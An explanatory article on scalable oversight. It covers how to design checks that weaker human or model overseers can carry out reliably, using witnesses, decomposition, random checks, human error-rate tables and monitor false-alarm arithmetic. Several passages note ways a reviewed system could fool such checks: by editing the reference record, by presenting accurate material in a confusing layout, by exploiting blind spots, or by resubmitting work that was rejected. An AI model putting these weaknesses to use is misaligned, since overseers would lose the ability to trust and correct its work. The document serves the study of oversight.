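# Designing oversight tasks simple enough for weaker overseers to carry out reliably

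## What does it mean to make an overseer's task simple enough?

AI systems now write software, proofs and analyses that the people asking for them could not have written, and someone still has to decide whether to accept the results. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, a post on an AI safety forum, defines it as developing techniques for assessing an AI's actions that work even if the AI is very smart and knowledgeable. One approach is to simplify the overseer's task rather than improve the overseer's abilities. The designer asks the reviewer questions like "does this figure match the one in the ledger?", which they will almost never get wrong, rather than whether a thousand lines of code are sound. The designer chooses these questions so that their answers together answer the larger one.

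The overseer is the person or model that decides whether to accept an AI system's output or action. A weaker overseer is one that could not have produced the work, or that knows less than the system that did. A check is a single question for the overseer, with a fixed procedure and a pass-or-fail answer. A check or a whole review gives a false pass when it accepts something wrong and a false alarm when it rejects something right.

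Overseers are often weak because they lack time rather than understanding. The forum post argues that the central case for scalable oversight is an AI that takes very many actions, each of which a person could eventually understand, but nobody will spend what it would take to review them all. For example, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) starts from the observation that AI coding agents produce code faster than humans can review it. Reviews also need to be quick because an agent may have to sit idle while someone reviews a risky action. So whether a task is simple enough depends on the overseer's budget for each action as well as on their ability.

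Asking the AI to explain itself does not solve the problem. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that an explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer. They instead ask whether the user can check the explanation's claims, a check that requires no access to the model's internals.

### Ways of shrinking the job

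The most direct way to simplify an overseer's task is to show the overseer less at a time. Decomposition splits one large judgement into smaller ones and combines the answers by a rule, such as "accept only if every part passes". Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser who has to decide whether a long conference schedule is free of conflicts. Nobody can take in the whole schedule at a glance, so the organiser can split the task into checks of one room at one hour, which anyone can do. However, decomposition can miss faults that appear only when the parts are considered together. *AGISF Week 4*, a set of notes from a 2023 course on AI safety, describes an OpenAI system that summarised books by summarising pages and then summarising the summaries. Most results were good, but the method could miss the high-level plot.

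A question about a small piece of work can still be hard to answer. Two careful people might disagree, for example, about whether one line of a conference schedule puts the keynote in a sensible slot. A designer can often replace such a judgement with a comparison against a fixed record, such as checking whether the room list shows enough seats in the hall for the number of people registered. The overseer then only needs to read two entries correctly. The system under review must not be able to change the record, because a system that can edit the room list can make any schedule pass.

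The remaining way to simplify the task is to have the stronger party supply a witness, which is extra material that makes an answer easy to check. Some answers already contain one. Philipp's example is the solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a set of logical constraints. If it reports that a solution exists, it can print the solution, and anyone can check it against the constraints. If it reports that none exists, the overseer has nothing to check unless the solver also supplies a certificate, a proof that a small separate program can check.

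In mathematics, an answer can be much easier to check than to find. The Jacobian conjecture held that a certain kind of polynomial map (one whose Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant) can always be reversed. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Fable 5 to find a counterexample, which he announced in a tiny social media post, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out the map in three lines and gives three different points that it sends to the same place, which means it can't be reversed. Anyone who can multiply fractions can check the three points, and a brief calculation confirms the determinant. To find such a map, Tao counts 1,299 equations that must hold at once, with only 120 adjustable coefficients, and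 he thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to succeed.

In a 2004 announcement, which Agol (2004) forwarded to a mathematics newsgroup in *lectures on Jacobian conjecture*, Mel Hochster reported that he had spent about a hundred hours checking every detail of a claimed proof of the two-variable case and that it was correct. Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture* records a flaw that the proof's author was still trying to repair, and Tao lists the two-variable case as open. Hochster was a careful expert, but he had to follow a long argument in which any step might fail, whereas the readers of 2026 had to evaluate one formula.

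### A seating plan and its proof

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) studies programs that return a witness with every answer. Its first example is a question about graphs, which can be illustrated by asking whether six dinner guests, some of whom are known to quarrel with each other, can sit at two tables so that no quarrelling pair shares one.

Suppose there are six quarrels and the planner, which could be an AI system, answers yes. Its witness is a seating plan that puts Ana, Cleo and Eva at table 1 and Ben, Dev and Finn at table 2. The overseer checks the plan against each quarrel on the list.

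| Quarrel | Tables | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 1 and 2 | pass |
| Ben and Cleo | 2 and 1 | pass |
| Cleo and Dev | 1 and 2 | pass |
| Dev and Eva | 2 and 1 | pass |
| Eva and Finn | 1 and 2 | pass |
| Cleo and Finn | 1 and 2 | pass |

Now Ana falls out with Eva, and the planner answers no. If the planner gave no proof, the overseer would have to try every arrangement, of which there are 32 for six guests and more than 500 quadrillion for sixty. So the planner also supplies a ring of quarrels, Ana–Ben–Cleo–Dev–Eva–Ana. To verify the answer, the overseer only needs to check that each of the five links is on the list and that five is odd. If Ana sits at table 1, Ben must sit at table 2, Cleo at 1, Dev at 2 and Eva at 1, which puts Eva at the same table as Ana despite their quarrel. Any ring with an odd number of links fails in the same way.

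The overseer only has to see that an odd ring rules out a valid seating. It does not need to know how the planner found the ring. (The planner seats one guest, sends everyone that guest quarrels with to the other table, and repeats this for each newly seated guest, noting who forced each move. If two enemies end up at the same table, the planner traces the notes back from both of them until the two trails meet, which completes a ring.) The overseer also does not need the harder theorem that every party with no valid seating contains an odd ring. That theorem matters to the planner's designer, who needs to know that there will always be a witness to find.

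This puzzle is easy to solve as well as to check, so it is a weak example of how much easier checking can be than solving. McConnell and colleagues consider a harder problem more typical, that of pairing off as many members of a group as possible when only certain pairs are allowed. In LEDA, a software library that Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher developed, the program that finds the pairing has 280 lines, and the program that checks its witness has 26.

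McConnell and colleagues ask for two properties in a good witness, and admit that neither has a strict mathematical definition. It must be trivial to tell whether the witness is valid, and there must be a simple proof that a valid witness guarantees that the answer is correct. A witness needs both properties to be useful. A complete record of a program's computation is easy to check step by step, but proving that the record guarantees a correct answer would require proving the whole program correct. An AI agent's full log of its actions has much the same weakness. At the other extreme, a designer could drop the witness and define the check as "is the answer correct?", which needs no proof but leaves the overseer with the original problem.

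### Where the idea came from

People have long checked results without redoing the work. McConnell and colleagues trace one method for checking multiplication back to al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra. The modern theory begins with *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, in which Blum and Kannan (1989) asked how to tell whether a program's output is right on a given input, regardless of what it does on other inputs. Their checkers can call the suspect program again on other inputs, and they catch a wrong answer with high probability. McConnell and colleagues object that the theory assumes the checker is correct but lets it be arbitrarily complex, as long as it runs reasonably fast. They assume that programmers reliably get only the simplest tasks right, so writing the checker has to be one of those tasks.

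That assumption came from experience. In 1991 the LEDA library added a program that decided whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. In 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a network that the program had classified as impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing that had no crossings. The algorithm was well known and correct, but the code had a bug that took them some days to find. They concluded that a program should justify its answers in a form its users can easily check. According to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019), they then reimplemented all of the library's algorithms on this principle, after which an error could go unnoticed only if a program produced a wrong output and the checker failed to catch the invalid certificate.

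AI safety researchers approached the idea through human reasoning. The non-profit Ought studied factored cognition, which means breaking sophisticated thinking into many small and mostly independent tasks. Iterated amplification, proposed by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2018, would use such tasks to build a training signal for work that no single person can judge. Debate and interactive proofs, in which a weak judge questions one or more stronger parties, have a similar aim. It is still unclear how much thinking can be divided this way. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against "The World", a large group of amateurs coordinated by strong players. *AGISF Week 4* cites the game as a sign that many small contributions do not always add up to expertise, but still considers decomposition useful for verifying work, which is easier than producing it.

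### What "without error" can mean

No overseer is perfect, so a claim that a task is simple enough has to include limits on the overseer's error rate. Zhang and colleagues define such limits for a human verifier who sometimes makes mistakes, whereas the classical theory of interactive proofs treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. They call a review (δ, γ)-certified if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and accepts a true claim from an honest system with probability at least 1 − γ. With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.1, a false claim has at most a 1% chance of being accepted, and a true claim from an honest system has at least a 90% chance.

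The limit on false claims holds for each claim separately and for any strategy the AI might use. This is a much stronger guarantee than a good average score, which can hide a blind spot that a capable system might learn to exploit. However, whoever sets up the review has to establish how often a check can pass a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly, because the theorem assumes both figures are known.

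Those two figures correspond to two ways of missing a fault. In an exposure failure, the fault does not show in anything the overseer is asked to look at, so even perfect checking misses it. In an execution error, the check is sound and the overseer carries it out incorrectly. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, a system for verifying informal reasoning, write the total as a sum, which in the terms used here reads:

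P(miss) = P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(overseer misses it, given that it is exposed)

Suppose that one fault in ten is hidden from the overseer, and that the overseer overlooks 2 percent of the rest. The chance of missing a given fault is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 11.8 percent. A flawless overseer would lower this only to 10 percent, while halving the share of hidden faults would lower it to 6.9 percent. Making each check easier reduces only the 2 percent, so past a certain point it helps little.

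A good witness reduces the other term. In the seating example the first term is zero, because a plan that passes on every quarrel is valid, provided that the list of quarrels is complete. If the planner drew up the list and left one out, every check would pass and two enemies would share a table. McConnell and colleagues warn of a similar problem with programs that sort a list. A program could throw away half the entries and return the rest in order, so the checker must confirm both that the output is in order and that it contains the same elements as the input.

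Casting out nines, al-Khwarizmi's method for checking arithmetic, shows how a designer can bound exposure failure. To check that 12 × 13 = 156, add the digits of each number until one digit remains. The factors give 3 and 4, and the product gives 3. Since 3 × 4 = 12, which also reduces to 3, the check passes. But 165 reduces to 3 as well, so someone who swapped the last two digits would also pass, however carefully they added. The method compares remainders after division by nine, so it misses any error that is a multiple of nine. McConnell and colleagues give a version that divides by a randomly chosen prime, and prove that a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2^d. The designer can raise d by drawing from a larger range of primes, and at d = 10 the probability is less than one in a thousand.

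The conference organiser can also choose which requirement to check at random, but this works less well. If one of twenty requirements conflicts with the records and the organiser checks only one, they will miss the conflict nineteen times in twenty. Checking all twenty removes that risk but gives the organiser twenty chances to make a mistake.

Saldivar and Slivinski tested whether changing an argument's format can make its faults visible. Their system rewrites the argument as a series of before-and-after states, each with a stated justification, so that an unstated assumption should appear as an unexplained change. They planted one error in each of 95 machine-generated proofs and had GPT-5.5 judge the proofs both step by step in this format and as a whole. The model caught 29 of 32 hidden assumptions step by step and 20 of 32 when giving a single overall verdict. As Saldivar and Slivinski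 had predicted, the methods did equally well on arithmetic mistakes, which are just as visible either way, with each catching 19 of 20. However, the test does not separate the two terms cleanly, because most of the hidden assumptions were already visible enough for the overall verdict to catch, and the stepwise method also gave each step its own judge.

Some faults are not visible in the material an overseer is given, whatever its format. Saldivar and Slivinski give the example of an argument based on misreading "at most" in the problem as "at least". Every step follows from the one before it, so only someone who goes back to the original wording has a chance of noticing the error. The same limit applies to a monitor, a model that reads another system's actions and flags what looks wrong. Reading a log more closely may help the monitor catch a harmful command it skimmed past, but not one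 the log omits.

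## How often do people and models get simple checks wrong?

Even checks that look trivial rarely have an execution error rate of zero, so a designer who simplifies a check to reduce that error needs to know how much will remain. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), ask trainees to count the letter f in a one-sentence slogan. There are six, but readers tend to skip the three that are in the word "of".

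### Tables of human error

Engineers in high-hazard industries have put numbers on such mistakes since the 1950s, when Sandia National Laboratories studied human error in aircraft weapons systems. Practitioners of this discipline, human reliability analysis, estimate a human error probability, the chance that a person gets one particular action wrong on one occasion. Kelly and Boring give these ranges:

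| Performance | Typical error probability |
|---|---|
| Exceptionally good | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Average | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Poor | 1 in 10 to every time |

They add that people are much less reliable than typical hardware, and that regulators may be tempted to assume lower error rates, which is unrealistic. If the ranges carry over to oversight, an ordinary reviewer who is "almost never wrong" makes about one error in a thousand checks under good conditions, so a designer who assumes one in a million underestimates the error rate by a factor of a thousand.

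The most widely used method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out for the nuclear industry in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. An analyst splits a job into subtasks, finds the closest match for each in 27 tables, and multiplies the listed error probability by up to ten for factors such as stress and inexperience.

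A simplified descendant called SPAR-H starts from two error probabilities, 1 in 100 for a diagnosis, such as deciding whether to start a pump, and 1 in 1,000 for an action, such as restoring a pump after it fails. Judging whether work is sound is a little like a diagnosis, and comparing an entry with a record is a little like an action. Replacing the judgement with the comparison might therefore cut errors tenfold, though nobody derived the figures from that case. Time pressure can cancel the gain, because SPAR-H multiplies the error probability by ten when a person has barely enough time. In Kelly and Boring's example of restoring a plant's service water with just enough time, high stress and high complexity, the probability of failure is 1 in 10.

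Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, describe another method, which has nine generic types of task and 38 conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier M, and the analyst judges what share s of it applies, from 0 to 1:

error probability = nominal value × [(M₁ − 1) × s₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × s₂ + 1] × …

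Unfamiliarity with the task multiplies the error probability by about 17, time pressure by 11, distraction by up to 4 and boredom by 1.4. Suppose a reviewer normally gets a comparison wrong once in 1,000 times. Half the maximum time pressure gives a multiplier of (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6, and full boredom gives 1.4. The error probability becomes 0.001 × 6 × 1.4 = 0.0084, or about 1 in 120. On these figures, a designer should accept duller checks if that lets people work at a comfortable pace.

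These error rates are less precise than they look. THERP's rates come from reactor control rooms, bomb-building and chemical processing, supplemented by expert estimates. Kelly and Boring warn that experts often disagree and that people are generally poor at turning what they know into probabilities. Analysts express the uncertainty as an error factor. A median of 0.001 with an error factor of 5 means a 25-fold range, from 0.0002 to 0.005.

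More research has not helped much. Bell and Williams searched about 25,000 papers, abstracts and internet sources for data on HEART's multipliers, and only 180 papers met their standard. They left the multipliers for 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, in some cases because they found nothing that challenged the original figure. A later collection by the NRC still mixes expert judgement with operating records, simulator data and experiments. All of this evidence is about workers in other jobs rather than people reviewing AI output, so it supports little more than order-of-magnitude estimates and comparisons between working conditions.

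### Checking someone else's work

Overseers face problems specific to checking someone else's work. Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, report that high-hazard industries rely on two-person checks despite a lack of evidence that they work. At a British nuclear licensee, they found that these checks had become habitual, with little genuine scrutiny, and that staff assumed someone else would spot any error. Someone checking a superior's work might also keep quiet about a concern. Double-checking drugs is standard advice in medicine, but Watson and Sides cite a 2012 systematic review that found too little evidence to support or refute the practice.

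Checkers are also more likely to see what they expect to find. Watson and Sides give the example of one person passing information to a second before the second check, so that the second person misses the error because of a false expectation. An AI system's answer usually comes with an assurance that it is correct, which could have the same effect. To guard against this, the overseer could read the record and write down the entry before seeing the AI's version.

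Reliability analysts call two tasks dependent when failure on one changes the chance of failure on the other. This dependence can matter more than the error rate of either task. In a sample calculation from Kelly and Boring's course, an operator has a 0.01 probability of failing to close one valve and, after that failure, a 0.5 probability of failing to close a second, so both stay open once in 200 times. If the second failure also had a probability of 0.01, independent of the first, both would stay open once in 10,000 times.

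### When faults are rare

A good AI system makes few mistakes, so its overseer sees mostly good work, and people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. In a mock baggage search by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The same effect appears when people search for a letter T among Ls, so simple material does not prevent it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most one image in ten contains one.

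Training does not remove the effect either. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a setting where cancer was common. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in daily practice than in the later reading.

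The leading explanation is that people give up sooner when they do not expect to find anything. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes observers who inspect less of the image before answering "absent", and so answer faster and miss more. In eye-tracking studies, more than a third of radiologists' misses came from never looking at the area around the cancer. A narrow check that names the one entry to read leaves less room for an incomplete search, although these experiments did not test such checks. Narrow checks would not help with another cause of misses that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions, the habit of pressing the "absent" key. A reviewer who has approved several hundred items in a row could develop a similar habit.

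*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls people's tendency to miss rare targets stubborn. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and giving feedback on them. It also increased false alarms.

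Psychologists have studied a related problem called vigilance, in which a person has to keep watching for brief signals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signal disappears in those experiments, whereas a radiologist's image stays until the radiologist moves on. Watching an agent's actions scroll past live is harder than reviewing saved changes, because the viewer can't go back to something they missed. Time of day affects both tasks. Bell and Williams estimate that errors are about 2.4 times as likely around three in the morning, the worst time, as around four in the afternoon, the best.

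### Models on questions that people find easy

AI models also fail on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers put each question to each model six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would be right on a single try, on at least one of four tries, on all four tries, and on all sixteen tries across a family.

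| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All sixteen in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 89.4% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure, which is more relevant for an overseer that has to be right every time.

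The table also shows two kinds of unreliability: inconsistent answers and repeated errors. Flash-Lite often gets a question right on one try and wrong on another, so asking again can help. Astra's score barely changes between one try and four, so when it gets a question wrong, it nearly always gets it wrong again. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions that a model never got right, and half from inconsistency between tries. The questions a model never gets right limit how much a designer can gain by taking a vote among its repeated answers.

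These figures are not error rates for everyday checks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly without calculators or web search, and an independent reviewer attributed every miss to the person rather than the question. The researchers had already discarded every question that more than one of four people got wrong. The 9% error rate is far above the average range in Kelly and Boring's table, but these people were answering unfamiliar questions once, whereas a plant operator repeats a practised routine.

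Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and miscounting objects. On families of mathematical and symbolic questions, Astra scored 98.3% even on the strictest measure. A designer can therefore avoid a large source of error by giving an overseer model the text of a record instead of a screenshot. Reducing a model's reasoning effort to save money, however, adds errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort was reduced from high to low, its score on the strictest measure fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on the mathematical and symbolic families, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on the visual ones.

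Designers also cannot rely on their own sense of what is easy. Human and model accuracy were negatively correlated across question categories (−0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solve, and models did poorly at counting objects, which people find easy. A model that answers one question correctly may also fail a close variant. When one of the top twelve models made a mistake in a family of four similar questions, it usually got only one of them wrong. A designer therefore has to test a check on the model that will carry it out, using many versions of the question.

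Small models are attractive as monitors because they are cheap, but they can also make mistakes when following a simple text procedure. Kelly and colleagues found 132 such mistakes, 111 of them by the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different final answer.

Slips like these add up when a check has many steps. If each step independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, a 50-step procedure will be free of errors about 61% of the time (0.99^50). At 0.1% per step, the figure is 95%. Kelly and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which reliable completion dropped sharply as tasks grew longer, and research from 2026 in which consistency between runs improved more slowly than accuracy. The agents in those studies did complex work, where steps differ in difficulty and an agent can sometimes recover from a mistake, so the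 results do not give an error rate per simple step.

### Consistent answers that are wrong

A model's consistency is easy to test, but it does not show that the model's judgments are reliable. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judge models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each score 300 short answers from 0 to 100 three times. Nine people scored the same answers. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The people agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967, so disagreement among them does not explain the models' low correlations.

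Both models scored too high, LLaMA by an average of 23 points compared with the human scores and Qwen by almost 10. If a designer set a pass mark by human standards, these errors would produce false passes. Both models are old by 2026 standards, and Tiwari asked them for an overall score rather than the answer to a narrow question. The experiment therefore shows that repeatable scores can still be far off, but not how often a current model would get a simple check wrong.

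*Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found that models' overall scores on exam questions about Scrum, a way of organising software projects, were similarly stable, with standard deviations below 0.6 percentage points across runs. The paper cautions that a stable model can still be systematically wrong on particular items, for example by misreading restrictive wording. The wrong answers could also change from run to run while the total stays steady, so a designer needs to compare the answers item by item, and against a correct key.

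### What a flag is worth

When faults are rare, even a low error rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a monitor screens 10,000 items a day, and 1 in 1,000 is bad. It misses 2% of the bad items and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

| | Items per day | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 10 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| Good | 9,990 | 99.9 | 9,890.1 |
| Total | 10,000 | 109.7 | 9,890.3 |

The monitor flags about 110 items a day, and only 9.8 of them, or about 9%, are bad. In general, if b is the share of items that are bad, m the share of bad items missed and f the share of good items flagged, then:

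P(bad, given a flag) = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

Because good items are so numerous, the false alarm rate f affects the share of flagged items that are bad much more than the miss rate does. Halving the miss rate to 1% leaves that share at about 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises it to almost 50% and reduces the number of items flagged each day from 110 to 20.

Someone then has to review the flagged items. One in eleven of these is bad, and at that rarity untrained observers in the search experiments could miss 40% or more of their targets. If the reviewer did that badly, they would miss about four of the day's ten bad items, while the monitor misses one every five days. The reviewer's true miss rate could be much lower, because text is different from baggage images, but a designer would need to measure the reviewer as well as the monitor to find out.

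The 2% also depends on how the designer measured it. If a person did the first screening and the 2% came from a test in which half the items were bad, a fourfold rise like the one in the baggage experiment would make it 8% in real use. A model that judges each item in a separate call carries over no information about how rare faults have been, so it should not have this problem.

Measuring a low miss rate takes many known faults. If a reviewer catches all n planted faults, we can rule out only miss rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. A perfect score on 50 faults is therefore compatible with a true miss rate of almost 6%. Showing that the rate is at most 2% takes about 150 faults without a miss, and showing that it is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000. With a human reviewer, the designer also has to plant the faults slowly enough to keep them rare, as Evans and colleagues did when they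 spread 50 cancers over nine months.

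## When do many small checks beat one large one?

Splitting a review into many small checks gives the overseer more chances to catch a fault, but also more chances to reject sound work. Zhang and colleagues analyze this trade-off for a person who questions an AI system about one fixed claim, such as the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. In each round the person chooses a check, the system supplies the material for it, and the person carries it out. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it as soon as one fails or if the rounds run out first.

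### How passed checks add up

Let q be the highest chance that a correctly executed check passes a false claim. For example, if a check tests one of a schedule's 20 requirements at random, it misses a single conflict 19 times in 20, so q is 0.95. Let c be the lowest chance that the person executes the check correctly, and let a be the lowest chance that an honest system provides enough truthful material to pass the check.

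A false claim fails a round if the check exposes the fault and the person carries it out correctly. This happens with probability at least c(1 − q), so the chance that a false claim passes is at most:

r = 1 − c(1 − q)

The formula assumes the worst case, in which a check always passes when the person gets it wrong. For an organiser who is right 98% of the time, r is 1 − 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.951.

To decide when enough checks have passed, the person keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each pass multiplies the score by 1/r. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest chance of accepting a false claim that they will tolerate. With δ at 0.05, the threshold is 20. The organiser's score rises by about 5% with each pass, reaching 19.4 after 59 passes and 20.4 after 60.

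The threshold works for the same reason that nobody can expect to get rich at a fair game. If the claim is false, the score grows by a factor of 1/r with probability at most r, and otherwise drops to zero, so on average it does not grow. A score that starts at 1 and never has an average above 1 cannot reach 20 more than one time in twenty. This holds even if the system adapts its answers to the questions so far, because r limits the chance of a pass in every round, whatever came before. (The score is not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on how common true claims are.)

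A true claim has to pass every round. In each round, the system has to answer adequately and the person has to check correctly, so the chance of acceptance is at least a × c raised to the number of rounds. The table compares random draws with reading the whole list once, assuming that the system always answers adequately (a = 1).

| Organiser is right | Random draws needed for δ = 0.05 | Sound schedule accepted after those draws, at least | Reading all 20 once: conflict missed, at most | Reading all 20 once: sound schedule accepted, at least |
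|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% of the time | 60 | 30% | 2% | 67% |
| 99.9% of the time | 59 | 94% | 0.1% | 98% |

The 30% is a minimum, and the real figure would probably be higher, because someone who misreads a time on a sound schedule may still record a pass. But reading the whole list is better in every way. Random draws take about three times as many checks as there are requirements, however long the list is, partly because the organiser redraws requirements they have already checked. Even an organiser who never repeated a draw or made a mistake would have to check 19 of the 20 to reduce the risk to 5%.

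Longer lists would take too many rounds. For a schedule with 100 requirements and an organiser who is right 90% of the time, random draws would take 332 rounds, but Zhang and colleagues assume a budget of 20. If the organiser follows up suspicious answers in four rounds out of five and draws at random only in the fifth, the number rises to 1,663, because the follow-up questions have no guaranteed chance of exposing a conflict.

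### A check that catches any error half the time

Small random checks work much better when even the smallest fault would show up in a large share of them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Rusins Freivalds's 1977 method for checking the product of two matrices (grids of numbers).

For example, a system might multiply matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by matrix B, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correct product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the system reports 13 instead of 12. The overseer picks a random list of zeros and ones, say (1, 1). Multiplying B by the list gives (2, 4), and multiplying A by the result gives (10, 22). Multiplying the reported product by (1, 1) gives (10, 23), and the mismatch exposes the error. Of the four possible lists, (1, 1) and (0, 1) expose the error, while (0, 0) and (1, 0) miss it.

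The same is true of matrices of any size. If the reported product has a wrong entry, switching the matching number in the list between zero and one changes the mismatch, so at most one of the two settings can leave the error undetected. At least half of all lists therefore expose the error, and q is 1/2. The check stays equally strong as the matrix grows, unlike random draws from a list of requirements, which each become less informative as that list gets longer.

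Zhang and colleagues compare this method with multiplying two 20-by-20 matrices directly, using the same total effort and the same arithmetic tool. They want to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time. Their model gives these bounds:

| Review | Wrong product accepted, at most | Correct product accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One exact multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
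| Four random checks | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| Six random checks | 1.7% | 86.6% |

Direct multiplication would expose any error if the person did it correctly, but under the model the chance of that is 93.8%, so a wrong product could get through 6.2% of the time. Each random check is weaker, but five together meet both targets.

Five is also the only number of checks that does so. The limit on false acceptance sets the minimum number of checks, and the limit on rejecting true claims sets the maximum. In another of their examples, each correctly executed check passes a false claim at most 20% of the time, and the person's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls slightly with every round. Any review of 2 to 11 checks then accepts at most 10% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones. When a person has a fixed amount of effort to spread over the review, adding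 checks also makes each one less reliable, so giving the person more effort allows longer reviews. For some tasks, no length works. The organiser who is right 98% of the time cannot use random draws to reduce the risk of a false acceptance to 5% and still be sure of accepting most sound schedules.

The matrix comparison depends on an assumption about how demanding each task is. In the model, a person's reliability falls as the "cognitive load" of a check rises. Zhang and colleagues assign a load of 0.20 to the direct multiplication and 0.010 to 0.014 to each small check. If the direct multiplication has a load of 0.10 instead, that method accepts a wrong product at most 3.4% of the time and a correct one at least 96.6% of the time. It then meets both targets, and the small checks no longer have an advantage.

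Nobody has measured these loads, and Zhang and colleagues describe the values as illustrative. The five small checks have a combined load of 0.06, less than a third of the multiplication's, but they take 11,700 arithmetic operations, three-quarters of the multiplication's 15,600. Small checks may well demand less of a person's attention than the arithmetic suggests, but Zhang and colleagues tested no people. They propose an experiment in which people review the same claims either all at once or through small checks, with the same tools and total time.

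### Conditions on the guarantee

The value of c has to hold for every answer the system might give. For example, a system could present accurate records in a confusing layout, which would make the person more likely to make a mistake. An average success rate from a trial with cooperative answers therefore does not establish c. The organiser also has to write the list of requirements before the dialogue begins, so that the system cannot influence it.

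The guarantee covers one review of one claim. If a system can submit a new faulty schedule after every rejection, the chance that one is accepted within ten reviews could be as high as 40% with δ at 0.05. A designer who allows resubmission needs a stricter threshold or a limit on the number of attempts.

Questions that sound probing do not guarantee a reliable check. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one model challenged another's answers without a prescribed set of checks. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its answers to 198 graduate-level science questions, it accepted 15% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers and 67% of its right ones unchanged. On 513 questions from a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult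 claims, and so challenged only the parts it partly understood.

### Taking a vote

Another way to use many small checks is to repeat the same one. The organiser who is right 98% of the time could ask two colleagues to carry out each check as well, and go with the majority. If the three make mistakes independently, the majority is wrong with probability:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

This error rate is 0.12%, about a seventeenth of the individual rate. In the schedule example, the lower rate would raise the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule from 30% to 93%, but achieving it would take about three times the work.

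The designer also has to choose how to combine the answers. If a single objection blocks acceptance, three independent checkers who each miss 2% of faults would together miss fewer than one in 100,000. But if each also raises a false alarm on 1% of sound items, together they would do so on about 3%. When faults are rare, that would add many false alarms for someone to review.

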